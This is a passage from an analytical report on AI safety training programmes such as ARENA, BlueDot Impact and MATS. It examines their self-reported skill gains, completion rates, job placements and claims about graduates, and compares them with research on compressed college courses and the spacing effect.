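| Reinforcement learning | 3.2 to 6.4 | 3.2 to 5.8 | 4.0 to 7.0 | 3.0 to 6.0 |
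| Evaluations | 3.9 to 7.5 | 4.2 to 7.0 | 4.5 to 7.9 | 3.7 to 7.3 |

In one passage of its 6.0 report, ARENA gives lower starting figures for interpretability and evaluations. These are identical to the 5.0 figures, so ARENA probably copied them from the earlier report.

For 4.0, ARENA collected skill ratings only at the end, so the ratings don't measure how much anyone improved. On a seven-point scale, participants averaged 5.6 for interpretability tasks, 5.4 for reinforcement learning and 6.0 for evaluations.

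The later gains are large and consistent, between two and nearly four points in every subject and round. People who spend a week programming in a subject largely new to them surely learn something, but it is harder to say how much, because ARENA measured confidence and gave no test at the end. After 5.0, it wrote that the interpretability week had turned beginners into "competent practitioners", based on an average confidence rating that had reached 6.1 out of 10.

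Ratings of particular tasks rose more than the broader ratings. In 5.0, confidence in designing an evaluation went from 4.2 to 9.0. In 8.0, confidence in building a program that learns the value of its actions went from 3.3 to 7.9. Participants had just done these tasks with help available, so it makes sense that they felt able to repeat them. The broader ratings are probably a better guide to how they would handle the harder test of working on a new problem alone.

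Another difficulty is that people's standards change as they learn. Some participants in 6.0 said they had not realised at the start how much they didn't know. If they had rated themselves too highly then, the figures understate their progress. In the next two rounds, ARENA asked participants to look back and judge their first ratings. In 7.0, roughly equal numbers thought they had overestimated themselves, underestimated themselves and been about right. In 8.0, most thought they had been about right, a sizeable minority thought they had underestimated themselves, and two thought they had overestimated themselves. The direction of the error therefore varies, and because more people in 8.0 reported starting too low than too high, that round's gains may look slightly too large.

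ARENA also has no comparison group. Its participants were able and motivated, and many would have learnt some of the material anyway. Instead, ARENA asks them how long they would have needed to learn the four taught chapters on their own. The average answers were 10.2 weeks in ARENA 4.0, 9.3 in 5.0, 10.8 in 6.0, 9.4 in 7.0 and 9.6 in 8.0. If these guesses are right, four weeks at ARENA save at least five weeks of studying alone. But few participants had tried to study all of the material alone, and they answered on the last day of a course they had enjoyed.

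The guesses are more useful for comparing chapters, where they reveal a weakness in the skill ratings. In all four rounds, participants' ratings rose most in evaluations, the chapter they thought they could most easily have learnt by themselves. Nine of 110 participants chose evaluations as their favourite part of the course, the fewest for any chapter. A large rise in confidence may therefore mean that a subject is quick to pick up rather than that the teaching made much difference.

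Some people may value a bootcamp more for its structure than for its speed. One participant in ARENA 8.0 said the bootcamp had not taught the material much faster than private study would have, but had provided "the structure and motivation for it to actually happen". Someone in ARENA 5.0 had tried the exercises at home and begun to lose momentum after a week. BlueDot's participants said similar things about the accountability of a weekly discussion.

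O'Rourke and McDougall had recognised the problem with self-assessment in 2023, and proposed measuring learning by scoring projects on depth of understanding, originality, clarity and code quality. BlueDot has done something like this since 2024, when it hired judges for its participants' projects. ARENA's reports on later rounds still rely mainly on surveys.

### Satisfaction

Participants rated their overall enjoyment of the course highly, with averages of 9.1 out of 10 in 4.0, 9.3 in 5.0, 8.9 in 6.0, 9.7 in 7.0 and 8.8 in 8.0. (ARENA's 7.0 report gives the score for 6.0 as 8.7, but that was the score for teaching.) Everyone who completed 7.0 and 8.0 took the surveys, so those two averages include any unhappy participants who finished.

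The differences between rounds are harder to interpret, since each average comes from about 30 people and reflects more than the teaching. Enjoyment fell by almost a point between ARENA 7.0 and ARENA 8.0, while the rating for teaching fell only from 8.9 to 8.7. ARENA housed everyone together near the office for the winter round, 7.0. In the summer round, participants had a 40-minute journey and slept in rooms without air conditioning during a series of heatwaves, and several found the office too crowded to concentrate. They rated their learning lower than the winter group did in interpretability, but about the same in the other subjects.

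When ARENA asked participants in 4.0 what was the most valuable thing they had gained, they most often mentioned the people they had met. In 8.0, 18 of the 26 mentioned machine learning skills and 12 mentioned connections. Both answers are common in every round. A shorter course in the same office might provide many of the same connections, but ARENA has never tested this.

### Job offers

ARENA also asks participants on the last day whether they have a full-time position in AI safety that starts within four months.

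| Round | Confirmed positions | What ARENA reported about them |
|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 4 of 33 | no details of when people got them |
| 5.0 | 8 of 28 | most dated from before the course |
| 6.0 | 4 of 27 | some may have been existing work |
| 7.0 | none reported | four people were in hiring processes |
| 8.0 | 6 of 26 | all dated from before the course |

The apparent best result, eight for 5.0, reflects whom ARENA admitted more than what the course did. ARENA said most of the eight already had offers when they arrived, mainly for research posts or doctorates, and came to prepare for them. The same was true of all six in 8.0. Neither round therefore provides much evidence that ARENA helps people get jobs, although the course may help them do those jobs better.

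Some evidence suggests that the course directly helped participants look for work. In 6.0, one participant found a part-time role as a result of the course, and at least two others had entered hiring processes because of it. One person in 7.0 and two in 8.0 were in hiring processes that came about through ARENA or its office. ARENA called the two in 8.0 "counterfactual placements", meaning placements that would not have happened without the course, though neither person had been hired at that point.

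Most of the others were looking for work in the field or planned to. In 7.0, for example, 24 of the 29 were applying for full-time positions or intended to, in addition to the four in hiring processes. ARENA noted that the job market remained highly competitive. The survey was taken on the last day, so it could not record how those applications turned out. For this reason, O'Rourke and McDougall had planned after the 2023 round to contact participants again about six months later.

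Participants also became more confident that AI safety was the right field for them. Their average rating out of 10 rose by 0.4 to 0.7 points in each of rounds 4.0 to 7.0, and by 1.3 points (from 7.4 to 8.7) in round 8.0. The changes were modest, among people who had mostly decided already. Two participants in round 4.0 became less sure, which ARENA regarded as a useful result because they had tested their fit for the work with a fairly small commitment.

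A reader of the 4.0 report doubted that five weeks with all expenses paid was a cheap way to learn this, and suggested a hackathon (a short AI safety research sprint) run by the organisation Apart. ARENA replied that its costs were low for a technical programme because it paid no stipends, and that a hackathon could not replace four weeks of training. Open Philanthropy's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator* (2024) records a grant of £245,895 to ARENA that year. If ARENA spent all of it on the 33 participants in 4.0, each cost about £7,450, roughly twelve times what BlueDot said it spent per participant on its first five-day course.

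The skills could also lead people away from safety. An engineer who can build and train a language model is useful to any AI company, and one reader of the 2023 report remarked that ARENA seemed to have trained a group of potential capabilities researchers, people who make AI systems more powerful. McDougall answered that ARENA selected people who already knew and cared about alignment, and that most participants gave themselves a more than 70% chance of pursuing a career in technical safety. One of those participants then wrote that they wanted to work on alignment and were applying to several organisations, but had been without full funding for months and thought there was a good chance they would be working on capabilities within a year.

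## Whether people finish short courses and how much they learn

BlueDot does not seem to have published a completion rate for its five- and six-day courses, or a comparison with the part-time versions. It could probably produce both, because it teaches the same units at both speeds and its software has recorded attendance since 2024. That year, Jones reported that 67% of the June participants came to the eighth discussion.

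A completion rate is the share of participants who meet a course's own standard for finishing, which varies between courses. Under BlueDot Impact's *Policies*, which date from the older part-time courses, participants had to attend every weekly discussion and do the required reading and exercises beforehand. Anyone who could not attend was supposed to join another group that week, and those who missed a week could ask their facilitator to help them catch up. BlueDot could send a written warning to people who ignored the policy and, in very rare cases, remove them. BlueDot set the number of discussions needed for a certificate separately for each course, not in the policy. The first five-day courses required all five discussions, while the October 2024 alignment course required six of eight and a project.

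Perfect attendance is harder to achieve when sessions run on consecutive days. A part-time participant who misses a call on Tuesday has the rest of the week to join another group, while someone on a five-day course has only until the next day's session. A person who is ill with flu for two days misses 40% of a five-day course but may not miss any of a part-time one.

Other organisations have their own rules for completion. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Write up for missing attendance* requires participants in an eight-session course to attend seven discussions for a certificate, but allows them to make up for an absence with a piece of writing. On the *AI Safety, Ethics and Society Course*, participants have to attend the discussion phase and submit something from a four-week project. The rule can change the completion rate a lot. In BlueDot's June 2024 round, the rate was about 67%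 if finishing only meant attending the last discussion, but at most 50% if it required a project, because half of the participants submitted one.

### Completion at AI Safety Collab

AI Safety Collab, a volunteer-run programme in which local groups share teaching materials and facilitators, advertises a completion rate. Its 2025 course lasted eight weeks, with an optional four-week project, and participants could study either technical safety or governance. When ENAIS, the European network behind the programme, invited local groups to join, it gave the completion rate of earlier rounds as 63%, but did not say who was counted in the total.

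The figure matches one of two rounds for which AIS Collab Germany has published results:

| | Winter 2023 | Summer 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 118 | 83 |
| Attended at least one session | 63 | 60 |
| Attendance at the start | about 90% | about 78% |
| Attendance at the end | about 40% | about 48% |
| Submitted a project | fewer than 5 | 2 |
| Completed | 30 | 38 |
| Completed, as a share of those who attended at least once | 48% | 63% |
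| Completed, as a share of applicants | 25% | 46% |

If the 63% comes from the summer round, ENAIS advertised the better of the two results. Across both rounds, the rate is 55% of those who attended at least once.

The German organisers do not define completion, but it probably meant attending some minimum number of sessions. It cannot have required a project, since 38 people completed the summer round and only two submitted one. If the attendance figures are percentages of the 60 active participants, about 29 people came to the last session, so at least nine people completed the course without attending it. The organisers recommended stricter requirements for certificates, along with mandatory exercises and a final quiz or exam.

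The denominator leaves out people who never attended, who numbered 55 in the winter round, nearly half of the applicants. For spring 2025, the organisers changed their definition of an active participant from someone who had attended a session to someone assigned to a group. They then reported that 76% of accepted applicants had become active, an improvement on 73% in summer 2024. The two percentages are not comparable, because some of the people assigned to groups in 2025 will not have attended.

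ENAIS also advertised a satisfaction score of 8.9 out of 10. The only 8.9 in the German results is the winter round's rating for the feeling of community. Participants' average rating for whether they would recommend the course to a peer was about 7.8 in winter and 7 in summer. However, ENAIS may have used results from other countries.

The organisers estimate that between 25% and 50% of participants would not otherwise have engaged with AI safety. The higher figure comes from the winter survey, which about 18 of the 63 active participants answered. The lower figure comes from the summer survey, which about eight of 60 answered, so it represents about two people. Respondents were probably among the keener participants, and they cannot know for certain what they would have done without a course. The estimate is still useful because completion is not the only outcome worth counting. A person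 who leaves after three sessions, but would never otherwise have heard of the subject, may have gained more than someone who finishes but would otherwise have taken BlueDot's course.

### How a short course can look better than it is

The figures in the next table are invented. Each row shows a different way a short course can have a higher reported completion rate than a long one, even though it is no better at keeping people.

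| Invented assumption | Short course | Long course |
|---|---|---|
| At every session, 5% of the remaining participants leave | 5 sessions: 77% finish | 12 sessions: 54% finish |
| People with a free week finish 90% of the time, and others 60%, whatever the format | 80 of 100 participants have a free week: 84% finish | 20 of 100 participants have one: 66% finish |
| Each course accepts 100 people, of whom 70 come and 49 finish | The provider counts those who came: 70% | The provider counts everyone it accepted: 49% |

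In the first row, the share left after *n* sessions is 0.95 multiplied by itself *n* times. A five-session course could lose 7% of its participants at each session and finish with 70%, while an eight-session course that loses 5% each time finishes with 66%. The number of sessions therefore matters when comparing BlueDot's current courses with its old twelve-week ones, but less when comparing the two versions of AGI Strategy, which both have five sessions. If people leave mainly because of illness, travel or new jobs, though, the risk depends on the number of days rather than the number of sessions, and a five-day course would have an advantage.

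Participants choose their own pace, so selection (the second row) is the main problem for any comparison between the two versions. BlueDot could avoid this by asking applicants whether they could manage either version and randomly assigning those who say yes to one of them.

The choice of denominator can also leave out an advantage of short courses. If a course starts a few days after the provider makes its offers, fewer people will have changed their plans before it begins. The completion rate won't reflect this if the provider counts only people who attend the first session.

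### Compressed courses at American colleges

The best evidence on course length comes from American community colleges, which mostly teach two-year degrees and vocational qualifications. Many have started teaching a semester's material in about half the time, with twice as many class hours a week. Students at these colleges often have jobs or children, as do many of BlueDot's participants.

In *Fast Track to Success*, Matheny, Dell and colleagues (2025) compared courses of six to eight weeks with courses of 14 to 16 weeks at all 13 public community colleges in Tennessee. They used records of about 3.1 million course enrolments by 338,000 students between autumn 2015 and spring 2023.

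Their main method compares each student's results in compressed courses with the same student's results in full-length ones, which removes lasting differences between students, such as ability. It also adjusts for the subject, the college, the term and whether the course was online. A student might still choose the compressed format only for easy subjects, so the researchers added a second method. They used the share of enrolments in a course that a college had compressed a year earlier to predict whether a student would take it in that form. That share should depend on staffing and timetables more than on the student's own choices. The two methods gave similar results:

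| | Full-length courses | Change in compressed courses, main method | Change, second method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | 77.1% | +4.9 points | +5.6 points |
| Failed | 15.9% | −1.7 points | −1.7 points |
| Withdrew | 6.5% | −3.2 points | −3.7 points |
| Average grade, out of 4 | 2.39 | +0.24 | +0.25 |

Withdrawals fell by half, which accounted for about two-thirds of the rise in passes. That supports the idea that people are more likely to finish a shorter course. The pass rate rose by 8.4 points at Chattanooga State, which had compressed most of its teaching, compared with 3.2 points across the other colleges. Chattanooga State's result may be a better guide to what happens when a college adopts compressed courses widely, because its teachers had had more time to adapt their courses and its students could hardly avoid the format.

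The researchers also interviewed 44 students, 27 teachers and 13 other staff at three of the colleges. Students seldom chose courses by length, and some learned only after a course began that it was compressed. Selection bias is therefore less of a concern in Tennessee than it would be at BlueDot, where every applicant chooses a pace.

In interviews, several teachers admitted to marking compressed courses more leniently, partly because they had twice as much work to mark each week and partly because they thought it unfair to expect the same standard from students who had less time. One said that "your B paper becomes your A paper". Lenient marking could explain much of the rise in grades and some of the fall in failures. It is a weaker explanation for the fall in withdrawals, though students who expect to pass have less reason to leave.

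The withdrawal figures exclude students who leave before the 14th day of term. Two weeks is 29% of a seven-week course and 13% of a fifteen-week one, so if colleges use the same cut-off for both, the figures miss more of the drop-out from compressed courses. The true difference in drop-out would then be smaller than 3.2 points.

Some of the benefit may also have come from students neglecting their other courses. One student said her compressed course was her priority and that she had put off important assignments in two fifteen-week courses. Because Matheny and colleagues compare courses taken by the same student, worse work in the full-length courses would make the compressed one look better. An AI safety course could similarly lead participants to neglect their jobs, and no provider measures this effect.

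First-year students who took one compressed course in their first term were 3.0 percentage points less likely to be enrolled or to have graduated the next autumn than those who took none, while those who took two or more were 3.3 points more likely. These comparisons are between different students, so they are weaker evidence than the comparisons of passes and grades. The students who took two or more compressed courses also already had slightly better school grades.

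### Online courses

BlueDot teaches by video call, so the results for online courses are the most relevant. The Tennessee study did not report these separately. *Fast, Flexible Paths for Students* (Linden, 2026), a research brief from the University of California, Davis, discusses it alongside two studies that did, one from California and one from Virginia. The California study, which Linden worked on, covers 2.7 million enrolments and defines a short course as one of less than nine weeks. The Virginia study covers 448,000 enrolments and uses a limit of eleven weeks. Both adjust statistically for differences between students, courses and instructors, but neither assigned students at random.

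| | California | Virginia |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate in person, full-length | 69% | 76% |
| Change in shortened courses | +2.2 points | +2.8 points |
| Pass rate online, full-length | 65% | 61% |
| Change in shortened courses | −1.7 points | −1.9 points |

The online result for Virginia is not statistically significant, so only the California result is firm evidence of harm. But in both states, the benefit of shorter courses disappears online.

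Linden offers two explanations. Online students at these colleges mostly work through recorded or written material at their own pace, so the official pace of the course may matter less to them. Alternatively, shortened courses may help by reducing the number of weeks in which students have to travel to campus, which online students don't have to do anyway.

Whether BlueDot's participants benefit from a shorter format may depend on which explanation is right. They meet live, at fixed times, with a group that expects them to have done the reading. If the explanation is pace, a BlueDot course resembles a classroom more than a typical online course, and the shorter format might help them. If it is travel, they have little to gain, although they still have to keep their evenings or mornings free. The college studies don't show which explanation is right. *Design for success* (McDonald, Harwood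 and colleagues, 2017), which describes cutting online graduate courses in health from fifteen weeks to seven, found no comparative research on intensive online courses.

The benefit of shortening a course may also depend on the subject. In California, shortening in-person courses raised the pass rate by 10.8 points in biology and 8.3 in mathematics, but by only 1.8 in the humanities. BlueDot's courses on strategy and governance, which consist of reading, writing and discussion, are more like humanities courses. BlueDot's participants may also benefit less because of their age. In Virginia, the gain was 3.3 points for students aged 24 or younger and 1.7 for older students.

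The best evidence on whether students in compressed courses learn as much comes from Virginia. Students who took a shortened in-person course in their first term were 3.6 points more likely to take and pass another course in the same field later. For online courses, the figure was 1.6 points lower. Linden argues that this points to better learning rather than lenient marking, since students who had passed without learning much should struggle in the next course. But lenient marking could also raise the figure by letting more students take the next course, if some of them then passed, even if nobody had learned more.

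### Courses of a few weeks or less

The state studies cover courses of roughly six to eleven weeks, which are closer in calendar length to BlueDot's part-time courses than to its intensive ones. Colleges in Tennessee halved the length of a course, while BlueDot's intensive version of AGI Strategy fits five weeks of material into five days.

Davies's 2006 review of intensive teaching covers formats that include whole days of classes over one to three weeks. According to Victoria University's *Annotated Bibliography, Intensive Mode Learning* (2020), the review reproduced an earlier count of comparative studies. Twelve found no difference between intensive and traditional courses, four favoured the intensive course and one favoured the traditional course. A count like this doesn't show the size of any difference, and a small study that was unlikely to detect a difference still counts as evidence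 that there was none.

Davies also noted that no study had assigned students at random or assessed long-term learning, and that students on intensive courses differed from others in age, experience and motivation. Many of the intensive courses also had fewer contact hours. If students learned as much in less time, that would favour the intensive format, but differences between the students could also explain the result. Davies warned teachers about fatigue, cramming, superficial content and too little time for reflection. BlueDot's participants especially need time for reflection if they are meant to reconsider their careers during the course.

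A few studies have looked at what students retained. According to Victoria University, Eames, Luttman and Parker (2018) surveyed accounting graduates about their professional licensing exam. Of those who attempted it, 69% from one accelerated programme and 70% from another passed, compared with 64% from the traditional one, but the difference was not statistically significant after adjustment for age, grades and other factors. The study relied on respondents' memories. McDonald and colleagues cite an earlier study by Petrowsky in which students on intensive courses did worse on comprehensive exams. Neither result is strong enough to settle whether people forget more after a compressed course.

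### Spacing and memory

People might forget what they learn sooner if a course packs the same hours into a shorter period. People generally remember material for longer when they study it in several sessions with time in between than when they study it all at once. Psychologists call this the spacing effect.

*Spacing Effects in Learning* (Cepeda, Vul and colleagues, 2008) tested how the gap between learning and reviewing facts affects memory over unusually long periods. More than 1,350 people learned a set of facts, reviewed them after a gap of up to three and a half months, and took a final test up to a year after the review. As the gap grew, scores on the final test first rose and then gradually fell. The best gap depended on how long people needed to remember the facts. It was roughly one and a half to three days for a test one week after the review (about 20 to 40% of the week), and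 roughly two and a half to five weeks for a test a year after the review (about 5 to 10% of the year).

The first and last sessions are four days apart on a five-day course and four weeks apart on a five-week course. A gap of four weeks is within the best range for remembering something for a year, so the part-time version should have an advantage, but only for material that participants study more than once. Most sessions of an AI safety course introduce a new subject, and a participant who reads about interpretability in the fourth week and never returns to it gets no benefit from the spacing. The advantage is greater for ideas that recur, such as the threats that participants on AGI Strategy choose in the third unit and use in their plans in the fifth.

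What people do after the course may matter more than its length. Someone who starts BlueDot's technical course a month after an intensive AGI Strategy course will meet many of the same ideas again after a useful gap, unlike someone who goes back to an unrelated job. The experiment also tested memory for facts, but these courses have other purposes. A participant may forget the details of a technique and still remember that the field needs people with their skills.

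Providers have to weigh this possible loss against the gains in attendance and focus, since people who drop out miss the rest of the material. If, to use invented figures again, 80 of every 100 people finished an intensive course and 60 finished a part-time one, those who finished the part-time course would have to remember a third more on average for the two groups to retain the same total. The college studies suggest a smaller difference in completion, but BlueDot's older courses lost a far larger share of people than the 6.5% who withdrew in Tennessee, so BlueDot had more room to improve.

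The gain in focus depends on what participants give up. Teachers in Tennessee thought students concentrated better because they were taking two or three courses at a time instead of four or five. A BlueDot participant who takes a week off work has the same advantage, but one who adds five hours a day to a full-time job doesn't, and has less time to sleep and think than a participant on the part-time version. Participants may also get to know each other less well. In a survey by Matheny and colleagues, students felt as close to their teachers in compressed courses as in longer ones, but less close to other students.

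Measurements on the last day of a course cannot show how much people will forget. Scott (2003), a review that Victoria University also summarises, reported that students on intensive courses found it easier to recall information because they had learned it more recently. That helps them in a final exam, but the exam does not measure what they will remember the following year. ARENA's skill ratings have the same limitation because participants give them on the last day. To compare its two formats, BlueDot could send graduates of both a short test six months later, though it would have to persuade them to take it.

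### Lens Academy's recall exercises

Another course provider, Lens Academy, has tried to help participants remember more of the material through its exercises. In *Reflections on Lens Academy*, a participant describes its six-week introductory course, which had weekly discussions and relied mainly on one book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. After each chapter, participants spent a few minutes writing down everything they could remember before looking back at the text. They then noted what had confused them and which claims they doubted, and answered questions that required them to explain or evaluate an argument.

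This is retrieval practice, in which people recall material from memory instead of rereading it, which tends to help them remember it later. It also shows them what they haven't taken in. The participant in *Reflections on Lens Academy* began to read differently, expecting to have to reconstruct each argument afterwards. An AI tutor commented on written answers, and Lens Academy marked tests against explicit criteria. Each participant also had a partner who checked every week that they had done the reading.

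The account comes from one enthusiastic participant who already thought AI safety was important, and it includes no test results or completion rate. Relying on a single book also limits what the course covers. Lens Academy's founder replied that the book gives a relatively compelling introduction to the risk of an AI takeover, but that the course would probably add other material, especially about the field and what participants could do next. Lens Academy's other courses use dozens of sources.

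The recall exercise takes a few minutes, so participants could do it after each text on a five-day course as well as on a six-week one. But it does little to space out their study, because it comes straight after the reading. To space it out, a provider would have to ask participants to recall the same arguments again some weeks later, which it could do by email after a course of any length.

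## What graduates did next

In the first half of 2024, BlueDot tried to find out what the 342 people it had admitted to its January 2022 alignment course had gone on to do. When they applied, 18 were working on AI safety. Two years later, 123 were working on it more or less full-time. BlueDot reported this as a rise from 5% to 37%, although 123 out of 342 is 36%. This was one of the long courses, and nobody seems to have published a comparable study of people who took a five- or six-day course.

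### How BlueDot traced people

Staff used the application forms to work out who was already in the field. They searched LinkedIn, personal websites and blogs for signs of work motivated by AI safety to find out what people were doing two years later. In January 2024 they also sent participants a survey.

BlueDot did not report how many people answered the survey or how many it failed to trace. Staff would probably have missed anyone in the field without a public profile, which would make the total too low. But "AI safety-motivated work" is a loose description, and BlueDot was judging its own course, so it may have been generous in borderline cases.

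BlueDot did choose a demanding denominator: everyone it had offered a place, including people who dropped out or never came.

### Who would have entered the field anyway

If all 18 people already in the field stayed there, 105 others had joined them. BlueDot divided the 105 by what they had written in their applications. Eighty-five had said they wanted to work on AI safety and had tentative plans to do so. The other 20 had shown no interest in such a career, either because they intended to do something else or because they had no plans.

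BlueDot staff compared the 20 people's original plans with what they had done since, and read their survey answers. They concluded that "most of the 20", which could mean as few as 11, would not have been working in AI safety without the course. By the end of its write-up, however, BlueDot estimated that none of the 20 would have been.

The reasoning depends on treating a lack of plans in January 2022 as a sign of what someone would have done later. But these people were already interested enough to apply for a course on AI alignment. After OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, many more people began to think about AI risk, and some of the 20 might well have been among them.

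BlueDot may also have given the course too little credit for the other 85. It credited the course with helping them find suitable roles sooner and do better in them, as they described in the survey. But many people who say they want to change careers never do, and some of the 85 might have given up without the course.

The table shows what happens if the true number of people who entered the field because of the course was 50% lower or 50% higher than BlueDot's estimate. The cost assumes that BlueDot spent its reported £440 on each of the 342 people.

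| | Half of BlueDot's estimate | BlueDot's estimate | Half as many again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would not be in the field without the course | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| As a share of everyone admitted | 3% | 6% | 9% |
| Would have entered anyway, perhaps later or less well prepared | 95 | 85 | 75 |
| Cost for each additional person in the field | £15,000 | £7,500 | £5,000 |

Even the highest of these estimates is far below the 105 people who entered the field. The estimate is more sensitive to mistakes about the 85 people counted as not needing the course than about the 20 counted as needing it, because the first group is much larger. The estimate would fall by ten if BlueDot were wrong about half of the 20, and rise by ten if only roughly one in eight of the 85 had needed the course.

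Getting people into the field sooner could also matter a good deal. If the course brought the 85 graduates in six months earlier on average (an invented figure), it added about 42 years of work. The other 20 could have done at most 40 years of work in the two years BlueDot examined, though they may have stayed in the field long afterwards.

BlueDot could have used the 108 applicants it turned away as a comparison group by looking them up in the same way. They were presumably weaker candidates on average, but the careers of those who only just missed a place would have given some idea of how often interested people enter the field without the course.

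BlueDot Impact soon used the result to ask donors for $5 million. Its *Case for support 2024-2026* changed the description of the 123 people from working "~full-time on AI safety" to being in "impactful AI safety roles", although nobody had measured the impact of their work. BlueDot added that it believed its newer courses were far more effective. It also planned to replace the four-week project phase with a weekend hackathon that summer, partly to see whether this led to more long-term impact. That could have been a useful test of a shorter format, but BlueDot does not seem to have published a result.

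### BlueDot's later claims

Since 2025 BlueDot has made several broader claims about its graduates:

| When the claim appeared | People trained by then | BlueDot's wording |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | about 5,000 | "Around 1,000 graduates now work in high-impact jobs" |
| April 2026 | over 7,000 | "hundreds of our graduates now work at Anthropic, DeepMind, and UK AISI" |
| April to November 2026 | over 7,000, later over 10,000 | "25% of our graduates land impactful roles within six months of completing a course" |
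| November 2026 | over 10,000 | "100s now working on making AI go well" |

BlueDot Impact used the figure of 1,000 in a job advert and repeated it in its 2025 plan for new courses. The April 2026 claim about Anthropic, DeepMind and the UK's AI Security Institute comes from its profile on a jobs site. The 25% figure was on its home page by the same month and was still there in November. The "100s" figure comes from its description of its technical course.

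BlueDot does not appear to have published how it arrived at any of these claims, and none separates intensive students from part-time ones. By May 2025 the 5,000 people trained included graduates of both twelve-week and five-day courses, so even a reliable count of their jobs could not show which format had served them better.

The claim of 1,000 jobs is compatible with the 2022 study. BlueDot Impact counts 400 participants in 2022 and 900 in 2023. If these 1,300 people entered the field at the same rate as those admitted in January 2022, they would account for about 470 of the jobs. The remaining 530 would have gone to about one in seven of the other 3,700 or so participants. Their lower rate is unsurprising, since most of them had finished their courses within the previous year and a half.

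The meaning of "high-impact jobs" is less clear. If BlueDot was right that only about 2,000 people worked full-time on AI safety, either the 1,000 graduates in these jobs made up half the field, or some of them did other kinds of work, such as biosecurity.

These claims are harder to reconcile with the one about "100s". About 5,000 more people took a course between May 2025 and November 2026. If two-thirds of them finished, and a quarter of those found impactful roles, BlueDot Impact would have added more than 800 people to the 1,000 it had already claimed. Some had not yet had six months to find a role, but the total should still have been well above 1,000. BlueDot may have used a narrower definition when it wrote "100s", or different staff may have written the pages without comparing them. In July 2026, BlueDot was still giving the number of people trained as 5,000 in one summary, three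 months after claiming 7,000 elsewhere.

BlueDot does not say who counts as a graduate in the 25% figure, whether the figure excludes people who already had an impactful role, or whether a three-month fellowship counts as such a role. It also does not say when the six months begin for someone who takes two or three courses in a row. If the figure is right, BlueDot's graduates now move into impactful roles much faster than graduates of the 2022 course did. The shorter courses might be the reason, but BlueDot has also become more selective and now gives some graduates grants and introductions to employers.

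In the May 2025 job advert, BlueDot also said it planned to place 1,000 people in high-impact roles that year. It does not seem to have said whether it succeeded.

### Why the programmes cannot be ranked

It is tempting to set BlueDot's figures beside those from ARENA, where at most eight people in any recent round had a confirmed job on the last day, or from MATS, a research fellowship of about twelve weeks. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of published evidence on hiring, cites a report by MATS that 80% of the people who took part before 2025 went on to work on AI safety. These programmes admitted different people and counted different things at different times:

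| | Who took part | When the provider counted | What it counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot's 2022 course | 342 people, 5% of them already in the field | two years later | roughly full-time work on AI safety |
| BlueDot's recent courses | "graduates", both formats together | within six months | "impactful roles" |
| ARENA | people who had passed a programming test and an interview | on the last day | full-time jobs starting within four months |
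| MATS | fellows selected for research | at various times after the fellowship | work on AI safety |

A programme that selects people who are about to enter the field will have a high placement rate even if it teaches them nothing. Suppose that 80% of one programme's graduates find work in the field, but 75% would have done so anyway, while 20% of a second programme's graduates find such work and 10% would have done so anyway. The first programme changes five careers per hundred graduates and the second changes ten. These figures are invented, but *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* similarly argues that a fellowship that accepts people less committed to the cause may see more of them leave, but also has more opportunity to change what they do.

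### A shortage of people or of jobs

Whether the field benefits from training people faster depends partly on whether there is work for them. BlueDot Impact thinks the main shortage is of people, and MATS has also called AI risk one of the world's most "talent-constrained" challenges. BlueDot's target of 100,000 full-time workers by 2030 would mean doubling the field about every eleven months. Existing AI safety organisations could hardly hire that fast, but many of the people in the "entire defensive workforce" that BlueDot wants would presumably work elsewhere.

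In 2026 BlueDot Impact asked more than ten hiring managers what they needed. *We asked AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* reports that the managers wanted people who cared about AI risk and could lead work independently from the start. They would accept a strong record in another field, since few people have five years' experience in AI safety. BlueDot concluded that the biggest obstacle for capable people was a lack of context, and recommended its own AGI Strategy course.

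BlueDot's examples of suitable candidates include a research lead with a publication record, a communications lead who has managed large budgets, and a policy lead with a strong network in government. A short course can provide context, but nobody acquires this kind of experience or contacts in an introductory course, whether it lasts five days or twelve weeks.

A survey of 38 leaders of AI safety organisations gives some support to BlueDot's view. *Survey results*, published by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, puts BlueDot's courses first in a list of recommended ways to prepare for a job. Several respondents thought a BlueDot course or a fellowship could give talented people, or those with one to three years of relevant experience, enough background in AI for jobs outside technical research. The people they found hardest to recruit included chiefs of staff, Mandarin speakers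 and people with policy experience. Someone who already has one of these skills might well become employable after a short course.

The opposing view is that employers cannot absorb the beginners they already have. The most detailed evidence comes from John Teichman, who interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders for MATS in late 2025. They described a shortage of senior researchers who could supervise others. Each can supervise only a few juniors well, so an organisation may have money for more staff but be unable to take them on. Employers therefore look for people who need little supervision.

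They also want strong evidence that a candidate can work this way. The interviewees trusted their own experience of working with someone, or a recommendation from a respected colleague who had done so, more than credentials, interviews or even publications. A facilitator who has spent ten hours in AGI Strategy discussions with a participant can say little about how that person would handle a research project.

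Teichman's interviewees expected junior technical work to become scarcer within two to five years as AI systems took over more of it. Some said that experienced engineers could spot bad design in AI-written code, while juniors often accepted it and left others to rewrite it. If the forecast is right, people who enter the field sooner may find more junior jobs open, but those jobs may not last long. When a reader asked how well MATS's 2024 forecasts had held up, Teichman replied that he had not assessed this formally but thought they had been right about the general direction.

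Both views can be partly right if the field lacks experienced people while most job applicants are beginners. A short course would then be useful to a government lawyer who wants to work on AI policy, but if its graduates are students who want to do research, it might only add to the number of beginners applying for jobs.

Experienced people also have trouble entering the field. *New talent is coming to AI safety* (2026) reports interviews with 18 professionals who were trying to do so and seven people involved in hiring or supporting them. One senior candidate went through eight selection stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. Seven of the professionals had come to see carrying on as unsustainable. Some interviewees said that employers did not know how to judge experience from other fields. In a comment, a reader with more than 20 years in public health said several people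 had told her that former government employees were too rigid for AI safety work.

Most of the professionals had come forward after reading an earlier article about the problem, so they were probably more frustrated than average. The hiring managers also had reasons to be cautious. One organisation found that candidates with impressive CVs did surprisingly badly in work trials, while one with a less obviously suitable background did very well.

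If the field is mainly short of jobs, the 2022 study needs another correction. BlueDot estimated how many of its graduates would otherwise be outside the field, but some of them may have taken jobs that other suitable candidates would have filled. The field would then have gained fewer than 20 people, though it may also have benefited from hiring better ones. The correction is hard to estimate because a rejected candidate may find another job in AI safety or start a project.

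### Applicants for each place

According to MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, 2,203 people applied to its summer 2026 round and 126 received offers.

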